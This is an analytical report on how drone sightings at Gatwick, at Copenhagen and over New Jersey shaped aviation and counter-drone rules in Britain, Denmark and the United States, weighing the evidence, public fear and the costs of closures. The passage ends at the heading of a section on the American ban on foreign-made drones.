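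The pilot may have seen a drone pass very close, or something else, but an experienced crew was sure enough to report an impact that left no mark. That is a reason to be cautious about the hundreds of reports in which pilots only estimated a distance. Three days earlier, a United Airlines crew approaching Newark had reported a near miss with a drone, and hours after the JetBlue report, a helicopter pilot reported a close call with a remote-controlled plane near Kennedy. Three such reports in four days make the danger easy to recall, whatever inspectors find.

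### Did the public fear drones?

Polls suggest that Americans wanted rules for drones without being very frightened of them. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll in early 2015, almost three quarters of respondents wanted regulation, and about four in ten opposed private ownership of drones. In a 2017 Pew Research Center survey, more than half of respondents said they would be curious if they saw a drone flying near their home, about a quarter said they would be nervous, and about one in ten said they would be scared (respondents could give more than one answer). More than half wanted to keep drones away from people's homes, probably more out of concern for privacy than fear of collisions with airliners.

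This is far from the dread that people felt about nuclear power in Slovic's surveys, and it does not fit well with the idea that a terrified public forced the FAA to act. Fear may still have played a part, because a person can be calm about a drone over the garden but afraid of one in a jet engine.

In comments to the agency, air ambulance operators and crop-dusting pilots, who fly low in small aircraft, asked for registration of every drone that could come near them. The crop dusters opposed any exemption for light drones, pointing out that a mallard can break the windscreen of an agricultural plane. The police department of Arlington, Texas, also wanted every drone registered. Retailers and toy makers wanted exemptions for toys, and hobbyists objected in large numbers. Most of those who asked for the strictest rule would be in the cockpit if a drone broke through the windscreen, so they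 had more reason to worry than most passengers.

Some people also worried about what the public might demand later. An intelligence official told Gettinger and Michel that a catastrophic collision would provoke a regulatory backlash severe enough to hold back the whole drone industry. Anyone who shared that view would have seen a $5 registration fee as a small expense for reducing that risk. The FAA never gave this as a reason for its rule.

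## Drone reports that closed airports: Gatwick in 2018 and Copenhagen in 2025

In December 2018, reports of drones stopped flights at Gatwick, Britain's second-busiest airport, for about 30 hours. In September 2025, similar reports closed Copenhagen Airport for several hours, and then other airports in the region. No drone hit a plane in either case, and police never found the pilots. As with the American sightings of 2015, officials had to act on what people thought they had seen, but this time they closed airports, which was expensive.

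### Thirty hours at Gatwick

Soon after nine in the evening on 19 December 2018, an airport security officer reported two drones, and Gatwick halted its flights. The airport shut repeatedly over three days as new reports came in. The disruption continued despite a huge police operation, and the authorities eventually called in the Army (Guernsey Press, *What happened during the Gatwick Airport drone incident?*, 2021). Sussex Police counted 1,000 disrupted flights and more than 140,000 affected passengers. The Independent, which gives slightly higher figures, put the cost to airlines at around £50 million in lost revenue and care for passengers.

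Late on 21 December police arrested a 47-year-old man and a 54-year-old woman in nearby Crawley. Police had about 40 reported drone sightings by then, according to DW's *UK police arrest two over Gatwick airport drones* (2018). Police released the couple without charge two days later, after newspapers had published their names and photographs, and in 2020 paid them £200,000 in damages and legal costs.

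*Gatwick drone investigation closed by police with no suspect charged* (Ward, 2019) reported that the count had risen to 129 sightings by the end of the investigation, 109 of them from witnesses the police called credible. FlightGlobal describes these witnesses as people used to working at Gatwick, such as pilots, airport staff and police officers. Detectives had ruled out 96 people. The inquiry cost £800,000, and the airport had offered a £50,000 reward. Although no one was charged, Sussex Police concluded that at least two drones had flown, because witness statements corroborated one another.

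Nobody gave the police a photograph or video of a drone, according to Wikipedia's *Gatwick Airport drone incident*. The chief constable, Giles York, believed that the first sightings were genuine, but that some later ones may have been of a drone his own force was flying.

The reports from 109 airport workers, pilots and police officers at Gatwick are hard to dismiss, and a small drone is difficult to photograph on a winter night. But the witnesses were not independent. After the first report, everyone at the airport was looking for drones, and a light they would have ignored a day earlier could easily be taken for one. If the first report was wrong, many of the others could have been wrong for the same reason.

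### The British rules

Four main changes to British drone law came into force in the years around the Gatwick closure, and the government had announced three of them beforehand.

| Rule | First announced | In force | Planned before Gatwick? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No flying above 400 feet or within 1 km of an airport boundary | May 2018 | July 2018 | Yes |
| Registration for owners of drones of 250 grams or more, and an online test for pilots | July 2017 | November 2019 | Yes |
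| Police powers to order a pilot to land, and to search for and seize drones | November 2017 | 2021 | Yes |
| No flying within roughly 5 km of an airport without permission | January 2019 | March 2019 | No |

Gatwick can plausibly be credited only with the wider no-fly zone, which came within three months. It may have helped the police powers through Parliament, but they took more than two years to become law, which does not suggest panic.

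The wider zone is a modest burden on hobbyists, who can still ask the airport for permission. But police called the Gatwick flights a deliberate criminal act, and flying a drone beside the runway was already illegal that December. Someone willing to break a 1 km limit would probably break a 5 km one too. The rule is better suited to careless owners, who may not realise how low planes fly several kilometres from a runway.

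### Parks without drones

British hobbyists have to follow council rules as well as national law, because councils control most of the parks and open spaces where people fly. McLachlan, Dube and colleagues (2022), in *The Chaotic State of UK Drone Regulation*, sent freedom of information requests to England's councils in January 2021 and then searched each council's website as a hobbyist might. They covered 310 councils and could confirm unrestricted permission in only 33. They could not readily find a drone policy online for 219. They found 56 blanket bans on recreational flying, ten bans with a few permitted sites, and 38 councils that required a permit and between £1 million and £10 million of liability insurance. Hobbyists told them that the permits amounted to a "ban by paperwork".

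Some councils had very weak reasons for wanting to restrict drones. In October 2019 a parish council in Kent wanted to ban them after one resident had complained about a drone flown on the playing field "in an unsatisfactory manner". Middleton-on-Sea, in West Sussex, wanted signs against drones solely because a neighbouring council had banned them and it feared that the pilots would come to Middleton instead.

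McLachlan and colleagues blame alarming headlines, and write that some councils closed parks simply because of the coverage of Gatwick. Their evidence is weak. Middleton-on-Sea made its decision in July 2017, more than a year before Gatwick. Nineteen district councils that reported absolute bans relied on byelaws dating from 1950 to 1990, written for noisy petrol-powered model aircraft. The survey also recorded the rules at only one moment, so it cannot show how many were new.

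The paper also makes the bans look more common than they are. Its figure of 73 per cent for councils with a blanket ban covers only the 77 councils with an easily found policy. Its table sorts 168 councils by their rules on recreational flying. The 56 with a blanket ban are a third of those and 18 per cent of all 310, so a hobbyist in England is more likely to face confusion about the rules than a ban.

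Their criticism of how Britain rates near misses is more persuasive. The UK Airprox Board, which assesses reports of aircraft coming too close to each other, gives each case a letter. A means there was a serious risk of collision, B means safety was not assured, C means there was no risk, D means the evidence was insufficient, and E means normal procedures applied. The earlier system, from the International Civil Aviation Organization, scored the probability of an accident and its severity separately. Calculating expected harm requires both numbers, but a single letter for the risk of collision leaves out how bad the collision would be. A toy that passes close to an airliner and a heavy drone that passes close to a small helicopter could both receive an A.

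The letter also depends on the report it is based on. McLachlan and colleagues point out that in most drone reports from airline crews, only one pilot in the cockpit saw the object. They go too far in suggesting that police drone pilots were to blame for the rare real collisions. They correctly cite a Canadian police drone that hit a Cessna near Toronto in 2021, but the drone that struck an Army helicopter near New York in 2017 belonged to a hobbyist.

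### Copenhagen, September 2025

On the evening of 22 September 2025, an employee at Copenhagen Airport reported two large drones, and within minutes the authorities closed the airspace to everything except emergency landings. BBC (2025) reported at least 35 diverted flights, and *Drones over Copenhagen airport disrupt air traffic* (Rothe, 2025) reported about 20,000 affected passengers. Oslo's airport also closed that night after a separate drone report.

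The next day Danish police said a skilled pilot had flown two or three large drones over the airport, apparently to show off. Police had not tried to shoot the drones down because the airport was full of people, according to AP's *Danish police investigate after drones flew over Copenhagen Airport for hours* (2025). DW reported that Prime Minister Mette Frederiksen called the incident the most serious attack on Danish critical infrastructure to date and did not rule out any culprit. Russia denied involvement.

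Danes had reason to be nervous, because on 9 September about two dozen drones had crossed into Poland, which shot some down and accused Russia. EBU Spotlight's *Drone sightings close Copenhagen and Oslo airports*, a fact-check by Europe's public broadcasters, gives this background and concludes that videos from Copenhagen show drones. The fact-checkers spoke to an aviation expert and worked out where the videos were filmed, but they also consulted official statements, so their verdict was not fully independent of the alarm.

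Over the following week people reported drones in Denmark, Norway, northern Germany, Sweden and Finland. The Danish airports of Billund and Aalborg also closed for a time, according to *Drones over Denmark* (2025), by the Polish research institute OSW. On 28 September the government banned all civilian drone flights from Monday to Friday, while European leaders met in Copenhagen (Silk, *Denmark bans civil drones after more sightings*, 2025). The transport minister explained that legal drones might be mistaken for hostile ones. The ban grounded every hobbyist and surveyor in the country, but it lasted only five days and had a clear purpose.

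### What the investigators found

The ban was based on the assumption that people were seeing drones. Nine months later, Copenhagen's police closed their investigation without a suspect. Jeppesen and Rasmussen (2026) reported in *Danish police find no proof drones caused Copenhagen Airport shutdown* that the police could neither confirm nor rule out that drones had been at the airport. The police also regretted their earlier wording about drones, Poulsen (2026) reported in *Dronerne over Københavns Lufthavn*.

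The Danish police seem to have been less cautious in private. sUAS News' *The Drone That Wasn't* (2026) summarises an investigation by the Danish outlet Frihedsbrevet into the employee who raised the alarm in Copenhagen. She had described a square object about 1.5 metres across, like a robotic lawnmower with a propeller at each corner, and a smaller, faster white one. She told investigators that she had never seen a real drone. Police interviewed her four times and had experts study a colleague's phone video. They concluded that the large light was a training plane from nearby Roskilde and that the small one was lens flare, a reflection inside the camera. When journalists showed her the video again, she agreed that it could easily be a small aircraft. Another colleague reported a drone later that evening, and police told him that he had seen the helicopter they had sent up to look for drones.

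According to DroneXL, the training plane's operator confirmed within three days that the plane had been flying in the area, so a plausible innocent explanation was public before the government banned drones nationwide.

The broadcaster TV 2 asked all 12 Danish police districts for the results of their investigations, and none of the eight that had finished could establish that there had been illegal drones, according to B.T.'s *Medie* (2026). Police in central and western Jutland received more than 900 reports in nine days. B.T.'s *Midt- og Vestjyllands Politi har ikke fundet beviser for droner* (2026) quotes their chief inspector as saying that a large share were very probably sightings of helicopters, planes or satellites.

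The Danish armed forces disagree with the sceptics. Forsvarskommandoen's *Resume af evaluering af Forsvarets indsats ifm. luftobservationer* (2026), the Danish Defence Command's review of its own response, covers nearly 200 reports from military units between 22 September and 6 October. The command accepts that some of the sightings were very probably not drones, but maintains that several were, based on soldiers' reports and technical information. Observers at one air base used thermal equipment to confirm a sighting, and a naval crew reported four drones surrounding their vessel.

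These are stronger evidence than a light seen from a car park, but the review also shows why the total means little. The military did not know how many drones normally flew over its bases, so it could not tell whether September was unusual. It posted extra soldiers to watch the sky, and reports rose in the same period. Until 29 September it labelled every report a "drone incident", whether or not anyone had checked it.

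The most serious error happened on 28 September at Borris, a training area in western Jutland, where soldiers fired 43 rifle shots at what they took for a drone. In June 2026 the Defence Command said the shooting happened at about 20.20 and that it had found no relevant flights over Borris at that time. It acknowledged that staff had seen an object at 20.05 and that a flight-tracking service had shown a passenger plane, but treated the target as a different object that appeared ten minutes later.

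On 1 October 2026 the army withdrew that timing. *Dansk hærsjef innrømmer* (Grimnes, 2026) reported that the soldiers had fired between 20.06 and 20.08, as a plane of the Norwegian airline Widerøe passed. The army chief, Peter Boysen, insisted that they had not fired towards it. B.T.'s *Forsvaret erkender fejl men afviser skud mod fly* (2026) adds that the military still thinks the target was probably a drone. That is harder to believe now that the army no longer puts a quarter of an hour between the plane and the shots. Journalists at the broadcaster DR had already found that the plane's lights and propeller noise matched the soldiers' descriptions.

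Rasmus Dahlberg, a researcher at Roskilde University, told DR that if there were no hostile drones, Denmark had in effect been "waging a hybrid war against ourselves", according to Militarnyi's *Hybrid War Against Ourselves*. Hybrid war means hostile acts short of open fighting, such as sabotage and cyberattacks. Justice Minister Nicolai Wammen defended the response by pointing to cyberattacks on European airports, the situation in Poland and the coming summit. He added that adversaries in hybrid warfare do not reveal themselves. That may be true, but it means a lack of evidence can never count against the theory of a hybrid attack.

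### Two ways to be wrong

The people deciding whether to close an airport after a drone report do not know what is in the sky. They may close it when there is no threat, which is a false alarm, or keep it open when there is one, which is a missed threat. A missed threat could kill hundreds of people, so it can make sense to close the airport even when the report is probably false.

If the Gatwick closure cost airlines £50 million over 30 hours, each hour cost them about £1.7 million. Suppose the loss of a full airliner is valued at £1 billion. Closing for an hour is worthwhile if it reduces the chance of such a disaster by more than about 1 in 600.

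Now suppose a report has only a 10 per cent chance of being true. If it is true, there is a 1 in 10 chance that the drone's pilot means to bring down a plane, and a hostile pilot has a 1 in 5 chance of succeeding within the hour. Together, these give a 1 in 500 chance of disaster, or an expected loss of £2 million. Closing the airport is slightly better, even though the report is probably false and there is a 99 per cent chance that nobody means any harm.

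The answer depends heavily on the guess about the pilot's intent. If only 1 real drone in 100 has a hostile pilot, the expected loss falls to £200,000 and the airport should stay open, unless an accidental collision is much more likely to bring down an airliner than the record so far suggests. The best argument for Copenhagen's decision is that, two weeks after drones had entered Poland, an official could reasonably think an attack far more likely than in an ordinary year. By 29 September, nothing indicated that the drones' operators had meant to harm people or property, according to the minutes of a meeting held by the city's police (Københavns Politi, 2025), but nobody knew that on the first night.

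A half-hour closure causes little disruption and gives officials time to check radar and flight records. The disruption then grows by the hour, while the chance that the threat is real ought to fall if nobody can find a drone. The second day at Gatwick is therefore harder to defend than the first hour. Officials there would reply that the sightings kept coming and that each seemed to make a real threat more likely again, but that reasoning holds only if the new sightings were independent of the first.

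Officials also have reputations to protect, like the official who sounds worried about a harmless chemical spill, while airlines and passengers pay most of the cost of a needless closure. Officials will therefore tend to close airports more often than the costs and benefits justify. Each closure may also lead to more reports, as people start watching the sky for drones.

This does not justify everything officials do after a report. Closing an airport is reversible, while arresting the wrong people or firing near a passenger plane can do lasting harm. The authorities could also have closed Copenhagen's airport without announcing an attack, and described the objects as unidentified.

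Better equipment would reduce both mistakes. McNabb (2026), in *Danish Investigation Finds No Proof Drones Caused Copenhagen Airport Shutdown*, argues that radar, radio receivers, cameras and microphones can together distinguish drones from planes and birds, but that many airports still have only limited sensors. McNabb has a stake in the drone industry, as editor of a trade publication and operator of a marketplace for drone services, but the Danish military agrees that it lacked such equipment. It is now installing more sensors and jammers at its bases, using a fund originally meant to give Denmark a wartime counter-drone force by 2027. The government redirected the fund towards protecting Danish territory after the sightings. Earlier in 2025, Folketinget, the Danish parliament, had already allowed the armed forces to neutralise drones flying illegally in no-fly zones around military sites.

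## The New Jersey drone sightings of 2024 and new powers to stop drones

Ten months before the alarm in Copenhagen, people in New Jersey began to report large drones in the night sky. The first reports at Gatwick and Copenhagen came from airport staff, but in New Jersey thousands of residents sent them in. Congress was already considering a bill on counter-drone powers, the legal authority to detect, seize, disable or shoot down drones. At the height of the scare, one senator blocked an attempt to pass it quickly, but Congress passed a similar bill a year later. Most of the New Jersey reports were mistakes, and this section examines what part, if any, they played in the law.

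### Five thousand tips

On 18 November 2024, New Jersey's system for reporting suspicious activity received several reports of unidentified drones near important sites, including Picatinny Arsenal, an Army research centre. The FBI opened an investigation two days later. On 3 December it set up a tip line, because calls about drones were swamping the state's emergency call centres. State officials counted four to 180 reported sightings a night, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Drones over New Jersey were 'not the enemy,' Trump's press secretary says*, though several people may have reported the same object.

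The FAA banned drone flights over the arsenal and over the Bedminster golf club owned by Donald Trump, who had just won the presidential election. Reports spread as far as Ohio and Georgia. Stewart airport, north of New York City, closed its runways for about an hour, and an Air Force base in Ohio closed its airspace for about four hours.

On 14 December, officials summed up the investigation in a White House press call. The FBI had received about 5,000 tips, and fewer than 100 had produced leads worth pursuing. Investigators had mapped the sightings and found them concentrated under the approach paths to the three big airports around New York. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) had lent the state police a drone-detecting radar and camera system, which had picked up nothing unusual. Three days later, four federal agencies said in a joint statement that people had seen lawful drones,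 planes, helicopters and stars, and that the agencies had found no danger to security or public safety.

Officials did not dismiss every sighting. Trained guards had reported drones over Picatinny Arsenal and a Navy weapons station, and a military official admitted on the press call that nobody had found the operators. In Boston, police arrested two men accused of flying a drone too close to Logan airport. But trained observers can also be mistaken at night. A Coast Guard crew reported drones off the New Jersey coast, and the White House concluded that the crew had seen passenger jets on their way to Kennedy airport.

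On 18 and 19 December, the FAA banned drones over 22 more places in New Jersey for a month and warned that the government might use deadly force against a drone that posed an imminent threat. FactCheck.org's *What We Know About the Drones* (2024) gives the dates. Residents who had heard on 17 December that there was nothing to fear could reasonably wonder why the government was threatening to shoot down drones the next day.

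### The explanation in the slides

By then the government had good explanations for some of the most alarming reports. The Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which runs airport security, had given these explanations in an internal presentation dated 17 December. DHS later released the presentation in response to freedom of information requests. Reason's *Newly Released Documents Show What the Feds Knew* describes how analysts had compared the reports with flight records.

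The most serious case occurred on 26 November, when firefighters warned off a medical helicopter coming to collect car crash victims near Raritan Valley Community College because of three reported drones. The crew abandoned the landing and looked for another site. Three commercial planes were then approaching Solberg, which has a small airfield and a radio navigation beacon. They seemed to hover in formation because they were flying straight towards the people on the ground.

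The illusion can be convincing. Suppose a plane flies directly towards an observer at 250 kilometres an hour and a height of 1,000 metres. As it approaches from 20 kilometres away to 15, which takes more than a minute, it climbs about one degree in the observer's sky, roughly twice the width of the full moon. A plane crossing the observer's view 20 kilometres away at the same speed would move about 14 degrees in that time.

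Reports of six or seven large drones coming in from the ocean had a similar cause. Planes bound for Kennedy airport were making a wide S-shaped turn off the coast, and seemed to stand still whenever they pointed towards the land or directly away from it. People reported hovering drones near the Salem nuclear plant while a military helicopter, a small Cessna and airliners from Philadelphia were passing. A "drone" reported to be spraying grey mist over the town of Clinton was a propeller plane in turbulence, with water vapour condensing at its wing tips.

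The Black Vault, a website that also obtained the slides, noted that they cover only four incidents. Officials may have picked those four because they were easy to explain. The match with flight records is strong evidence about the helicopter but much weaker evidence about the thousands of other reports, although the map of sightings under the approach paths supports the same explanation.

### Why people misjudge lights in the sky

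Frohlich, Christov-Moore and Reggente (2025), in *Predictive processing frameworks for perception can explain recent drone sightings*, offer a reason why sane and honest people make this mistake. They start from a theory that the brain guesses what is out there, compares the guess with signals from the eyes, and revises it if the two don't match. The brain can soon correct a wrong guess about a nearby object on the ground, because the object's shape, texture and surroundings show its size.

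A light in the night sky is a point against a blank background, with nothing to show its size or distance. It could be a drone 100 metres away, an airliner, or Jupiter. Because all three fit what the observer sees equally well, nothing corrects a wrong guess, and someone who goes outside expecting drones will probably take the light for one.

Checking a flight-tracking app doesn't always help either. Frohlich photographed an airliner cruising at 11,750 metres that looked as if it was near his town but was about 50 kilometres away. A witness who searched the app for planes overhead would find none, and might take that as proof of a drone.

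They also offer an explanation for why many witnesses refused to accept corrections. The brain gives more weight to what it has seen than to what it hears afterwards, and witnesses hear an expert's explanation long after the light has gone. People who trust the official correcting them are more likely to change their minds, but trust may not be enough.

The editorial by Frohlich and colleagues reports no experiment. Its account of the night sky is persuasive, but the sky over New Jersey was just as hard to interpret in November 2023, when no such wave of sightings occurred. Frohlich and colleagues accept this, and attribute the timing to social media, political anxiety and distrust of institutions. They are less convincing when they propose that the sky acts like a psychedelic drug and makes people see deep meaning in ordinary things. Their map shows UFO reports coming mostly from rich Western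 countries, but it uses the records of an American reporting centre, which they concede may bias it.

### How the alarm spread

The spread of drone reports from the first sightings to mid-December looks a lot like an availability cascade. The early sightings near the arsenal were odd enough to deserve an investigation. Then, on 3 December, the FBI and the state police publicly asked for information, and millions of people learned that there was something to look for. More people looked up, saw planes and reported them as drones. As the count rose, journalists reported it, and still more people looked up. As at Gatwick, the later reports were not independent of the first ones.

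Politicians of both parties amplified the alarm. Representative Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, repeated reports of drones the size of small cars or planes in a release from his office, *Gottheimer Calls on FBI & DHS to Deploy Assets*. Dawn Fantasia, a Republican in the state assembly, wrote "We know nothing, PERIOD" after an official briefing on 11 December and called for military intervention. The same day, Representative Jeff Van Drew, also a Republican, said on Fox News that the drones came from an Iranian "mothership" off the East Coast. The Pentagon denied this within hours, and he repeated the claim the next day with less certainty. Representative Chris Smith, another Republican, said that more than a dozen drones had followed a Coast Guard boat and that a foreign power might be responsible.

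Trump, who had the largest audience, wrote on his social network, "Let the public know, and now. Otherwise, shoot them down!!!" Van Drew also wanted to shoot the drones down, which would have been illegal. On 16 December Trump said that the military knew where the drones had come from and was keeping people in suspense.

In Kuran and Sunstein's model, a cascade grows as doubters fall silent, but in New Jersey the doubters spoke up early. Governor Phil Murphy said on 5 December that there was no known threat, and the White House spokesman John Kirby said much the same a week later. Officials announced that many of the reported drones were planes, but they did not publish their evidence, the maps and flight records that showed which planes. On the press call, a reporter asked an FBI official whether people were panicking. He replied that there had been "a slight overreaction", but only after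 saying that he lived in New Jersey and his own children were asking the same questions. Officials may talk this way when they are afraid of seeming to dismiss people's worries.

Reason calls the panic a self-inflicted crisis and argues that releasing the details would have done much to calm people. Brett Feddersen, a former FAA security official interviewed in The War Zone's *What Were The New Jersey Drones?* (2025), also blames poor communication for the hysteria. He believes the objects were a mixture of ordinary aircraft and approved drones, probably with some foreign probing hidden among them. He offers no evidence for the probing, and he now works for a company that sells counter-drone equipment. More openness would probably have helped with people who had seen nothing themselves, but it might not have persuaded the most committed. When the White House said the Coast Guard crew had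 seen airliners, Smith called it "profoundly uninformed".

In January 2025 Trump's press secretary read out a statement in which the new president said that the FAA had authorised the drones for research and other purposes, that many others belonged to hobbyists, and that "this was not the enemy". Trump had promised a report on the drones within about a day of taking office, but New Jersey 101.5, a local radio station, noted that it never came.

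### The harm done by fear

Nobody has linked an injury to a drone in the New Jersey episode. The fear was more dangerous, because people pointed lasers at what they thought were drones, and a laser can dazzle a pilot who is trying to land. The FAA recorded 59 laser incidents in New Jersey in December 2024, about 14 times the monthly average for 2023, when there were 49 in the whole year. Pilots who had heard about the drones may have been quicker to report a laser, but that is unlikely to account for the whole rise. On one Tuesday night, pilots of at least 11 commercial planes near New York reported lasers, and a controller spoke of "literally 30 of them", according to 404 Media's *We Are Getting Lasered*. The FBI and the state police also asked people not to shoot at the sky.

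The diverted helicopter belongs on the same list. If the TSA was right, three airliners on a normal approach posed no danger to it, and the crew that the crash victims were relying on had to look for another place to land because people on the ground were worried about drones. The firefighters acted sensibly given what they believed, since a real drone could have hit the helicopter.

### The bill that stalled

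At the time, only a few federal agencies could legally disable a drone. A police force that did so risked breaking federal law, including a ban on interfering with radio communications. The Biden administration had asked Congress for wider powers for several years and kept asking during the scare. Its officials were telling the public that there was no threat while telling Congress that the sightings showed a gap in the law. Reason treats this as cynical, but the two claims are compatible, because a false alarm can reveal that the authorities lack the powers to deal with a real threat.

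On 18 December 2024 Senator Gary Peters, a Democrat, asked the Senate to pass a counter-drone bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any senator can block. Rand Paul, a Republican, blocked it. In his speech, published by the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee as *Dr. Paul Opposes New Surveillance Powers in Drone Bill*, Paul argued that there was no reason to hurry because the agencies themselves had found no threat, and he accused the bill's supporters of exploiting "media-driven hysteria". He compared the bill to the Patriot Act, the surveillance law that Congress passed after the attacks of 11 September 2001. He also said it would let the government intercept the phones of innocent travellers at airports as long as it claimed to be stopping a drone. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) has also argued against such powers.

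The Senate settled for a much smaller measure. According to the Congressional Record, it passed a bill that only moved the expiry date of the existing federal powers from 20 December 2024 to 30 September 2025.

Congress did not expand the powers when public alarm was greatest, even though the bill was ready and both the White House and the Senate's Democratic leader wanted it. Part of the reason was procedural, because one senator can block unanimous consent. But Paul also drew his best argument from the agencies' own reassurances.

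### From the executive order to the new law

Trump signed an executive order on drones, *Restoring American Airspace Sovereignty* (Federal Register, 2025), on 6 June 2025. It cites drug cartels, deliveries of contraband to prisons, threats to mass gatherings, and frequent drone flights over military bases by unidentified operators. It does not mention New Jersey, although the mention of military bases could easily refer to Picatinny. The order created a task force and directed the FAA to proceed with a rule restricting drone flights over sensitive sites, which Congress had required in 2016. It also called for a national counter-drone training centre, following a March 2022 report to Congress, and told the centre to focus first on events such as the 2026 World Cup. Much of the order therefore revived plans years older than the scare.

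In October 2025 Peters introduced the Safer Skies Act, which gave state and local forces their own powers to stop drones and renewed the federal powers through 2028. Congress added it to the annual defence bill, as it had done with drone registration in 2017, and Trump signed it on 18 December 2025, a year after Paul's objection.

Supporters of the new powers mostly cited the World Cup. Bloomberg Law's *Counter-Drone Powers Expand After Trump Signs Defense Bill* (2025) reports that argument, and Trump's signing statement also mentions the major events the United States would host over the next three years. Prison officials had more everyday reasons, and a letter quoted by Correctional News (2025) cites smuggling by drone and drones that got in the way of emergency aircraft.

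The law does not let any police officer shoot at a light. An agency may act only against a credible threat to people, important sites, prisons or large public venues, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *CTIA Seeks Reconsideration of Four C-UAS Actions* (2026) explains. A rule of July 2026 divides the powers into two levels:

| Level | What certified staff may do | Certificate |
|---|---|---|
| Detection and warning | Identify, monitor and track a drone, warn its operator, confiscate it | Detection and warning certificate |
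| Mitigation | Disrupt, take over, disable or destroy a drone | Separate certificate from the FBI's training centre in Alabama |

Agencies must use approved equipment, report what they do, and limit how long they keep the data they collect.

The second level worries the wireless industry because disabling a drone often means jamming the radio signals that control it, and other people may be using nearby frequencies. In July 2026 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates radio, issued orders that cleared the way for police to use jamming equipment. CTIA, the industry's trade association, asked the FCC to reconsider. CTIA wants a carefully monitored pilot programme first, and argues that the FCC cannot exempt police from the ban on jamming when Congress left that ban in place.

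So far, few forces can use the stronger powers. Staff from only 46 agencies had completed the FBI's training by July 2026, according to the US Chamber of Commerce's submission, *Comments on the Department of Homeland Security and Department of Justice* (Crenshaw and Roberti, 2026). In an October letter, 29 governors of both parties asked for more training places and a course for prison staff (summarised in Walsh, 2026, *Governors Seek Expanded Counter-Drone Training For Law Enforcement*).

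On 9 November 2026 the departments of Transportation, War, Homeland Security, Energy and Justice signed an agreement on testing and using counter-drone technology. The FAA will assess each system for its risk to aircraft and can close the airspace around it if necessary, according to Newsroom America's *Five Federal Agencies Expand Counter-Drone Effort to Protect U.S. Airspace* (2026). This is a sensible precaution, since these systems could interfere with aircraft navigation.

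### The case for the powers

The best case for these powers comes mostly from recent wars, not from New Jersey. In 2025 Ukraine smuggled more than 100 drones into Russia to attack airbases. In the war with Iran, drone or missile strikes had damaged or destroyed structures at 26 bases and other sites with American equipment by August 2026, according to an Associated Press analysis cited in Newsweek's *Trump administration expands federal effort to combat drone threats* (2026). Small drones are cheap and anyone can buy one. Scientific American's *The U.S. Drone Panic Mirrors UFO Overreactions*, by a former head of the Pentagon office that investigates UFO reports, called the public's response irrational but warned that drones in restricted airspace are a real danger.

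Prosecutors accuse eight men of conspiring to attack a mixed martial arts event at the White House on 14 June 2026 with explosive drones and guns, and to kill the president and other officials there. The Justice Department's *Federal Grand Jury Indicts 8 Men in Conspiracies* (2026) lists the charges as conspiracy to support terrorists and conspiracy to murder. All eight men are presumed innocent.

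Officials cited the case when they announced the November agreement, and it shows that armed people in the United States have thought of such an attack. It is weaker evidence that the new powers are needed. DroneXL (2026) read the criminal complaints against the first five men charged and found plenty of firearms but no confirmed explosive drone. Investigators stopped the alleged plot without drone sensors. *19-year-old would-be attacker of UFC event sought to use drones* (Lybrand, Iyer and Rabinowitz) reports that one defendant's mother had called the police on 10 June because she was worried about her son. The event was at the White House, where federal agencies could already act against drones, so the powers of state and local police would have mattered little.

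The FBI also said that it had seized more than 700 drones during the World Cup. Most of the owners were probably careless, as most owners who stray into restricted airspace are, so the number of seizures does not measure how many attacks were prevented.

Supporters of the powers can answer that waiting for better evidence would mean waiting for an attack. The Atlantic Council's *Don't wait for a disaster to develop strong US counter-drone capabilities* (2026) makes this argument in its title. Police need to learn how to stop a drone safely before one appears over a stadium. And if the Patriot Act was a bad law made in haste, as Paul believes, that is a reason to write the rules before an attack rather than just after one.

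This reasoning supports the legal authority better than it supports every purchase made under it. The federal government has set aside $500 million for counter-drone grants. Suppose preventing a death is worth $10 million, so the grants have to prevent 50 deaths to justify their cost. If a successful attack would kill 100 people, the equipment has to lower the chance of one by 50 percentage points over its lifetime. If an attack would kill 1,000, five points would be enough. The equipment has other uses, such as catching smugglers at prisons, and an attack would do damage beyond the deaths, but the result still depends heavily on guesses about an event with almost no record.

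Flight restrictions for the World Cup also grounded commercial drone pilots who already had permission to fly, until the FAA added a way for them to reapply.

### Whether the false alarm helped

The timing suggests that fear in New Jersey did not produce the law. Congress had debated wider powers to stop drones for years before the first sighting, as KSL reported at the time, and the scare did not get the bill passed. When the law did pass, its supporters pointed to the World Cup, which had a fixed date and would bring huge crowds to American stadiums. That deadline probably mattered more than the events of December 2024.

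The scare may still have helped a little. It put a technical bill on the national news, and governors and members of Congress learned that their local police could do almost nothing about a suspicious drone. Peters brought the bill to the Senate floor because of the sightings, and a year later he got its successor into law. Nobody can say whether he would have succeeded as quickly without the sightings.

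A law can be justified even if a mistake helped to pass it, but the New Jersey episode supports giving police the power to detect drones much better than it supports letting them jam or destroy them. Local police needed a way to find out what was in the sky, and the people who reported drones would have been better off if somebody had promptly checked and told them what they had seen. Nobody needed to jam or destroy anything. If hundreds of police forces had been equipped to do so that December, some would have been under heavy pressure to use the equipment on what turned out to be airliners, much as Danish soldiers later fired at what may have been a passenger plane.

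*Are New Jersey's Mysterious Drones Really Back?* (Drachman, 2026) reported on 5 December 2026 that New Jersey residents were seeing strange aircraft again, so the next test may come soon.

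## The American ban on new foreign-made drones

The law that Trump signed on 18 December 2025 lets more police forces stop drones in the air. Four days later, the FCC barred new models of foreign-made drones from the American market. No crash or wave of sightings had prompted calls for the ban, and most Americans were paying little attention to drones. The ban is therefore a good test of the idea that strict rules come from public fear.

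### How the Covered List works

Almost every device that sends radio signals needs the FCC's approval before anyone can import or sell it in the United States. Drones use radio for their controls and video, so the FCC can keep a drone off the market by refusing approval. Under a 2019 law, the agency keeps a Covered List of equipment judged to pose an unacceptable risk to national security or to Americans' safety. Nothing on the list can get a new approval.

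Congress or a national security agency, rather than the FCC, makes that judgement, and the FCC says it must then add the equipment to the list. The first entries, in March 2021, included the Chinese telecoms firms Huawei and ZTE, and until December 2025 every entry named a company.

A listing originally affected only new models, so a company could keep selling anything the FCC had already approved. In October 2025 the agency created a procedure for stopping the import and sale of older models too. Their approval stays in place, so people who own the equipment can legally keep using it.

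### From a review of DJI to a ban on foreign drones

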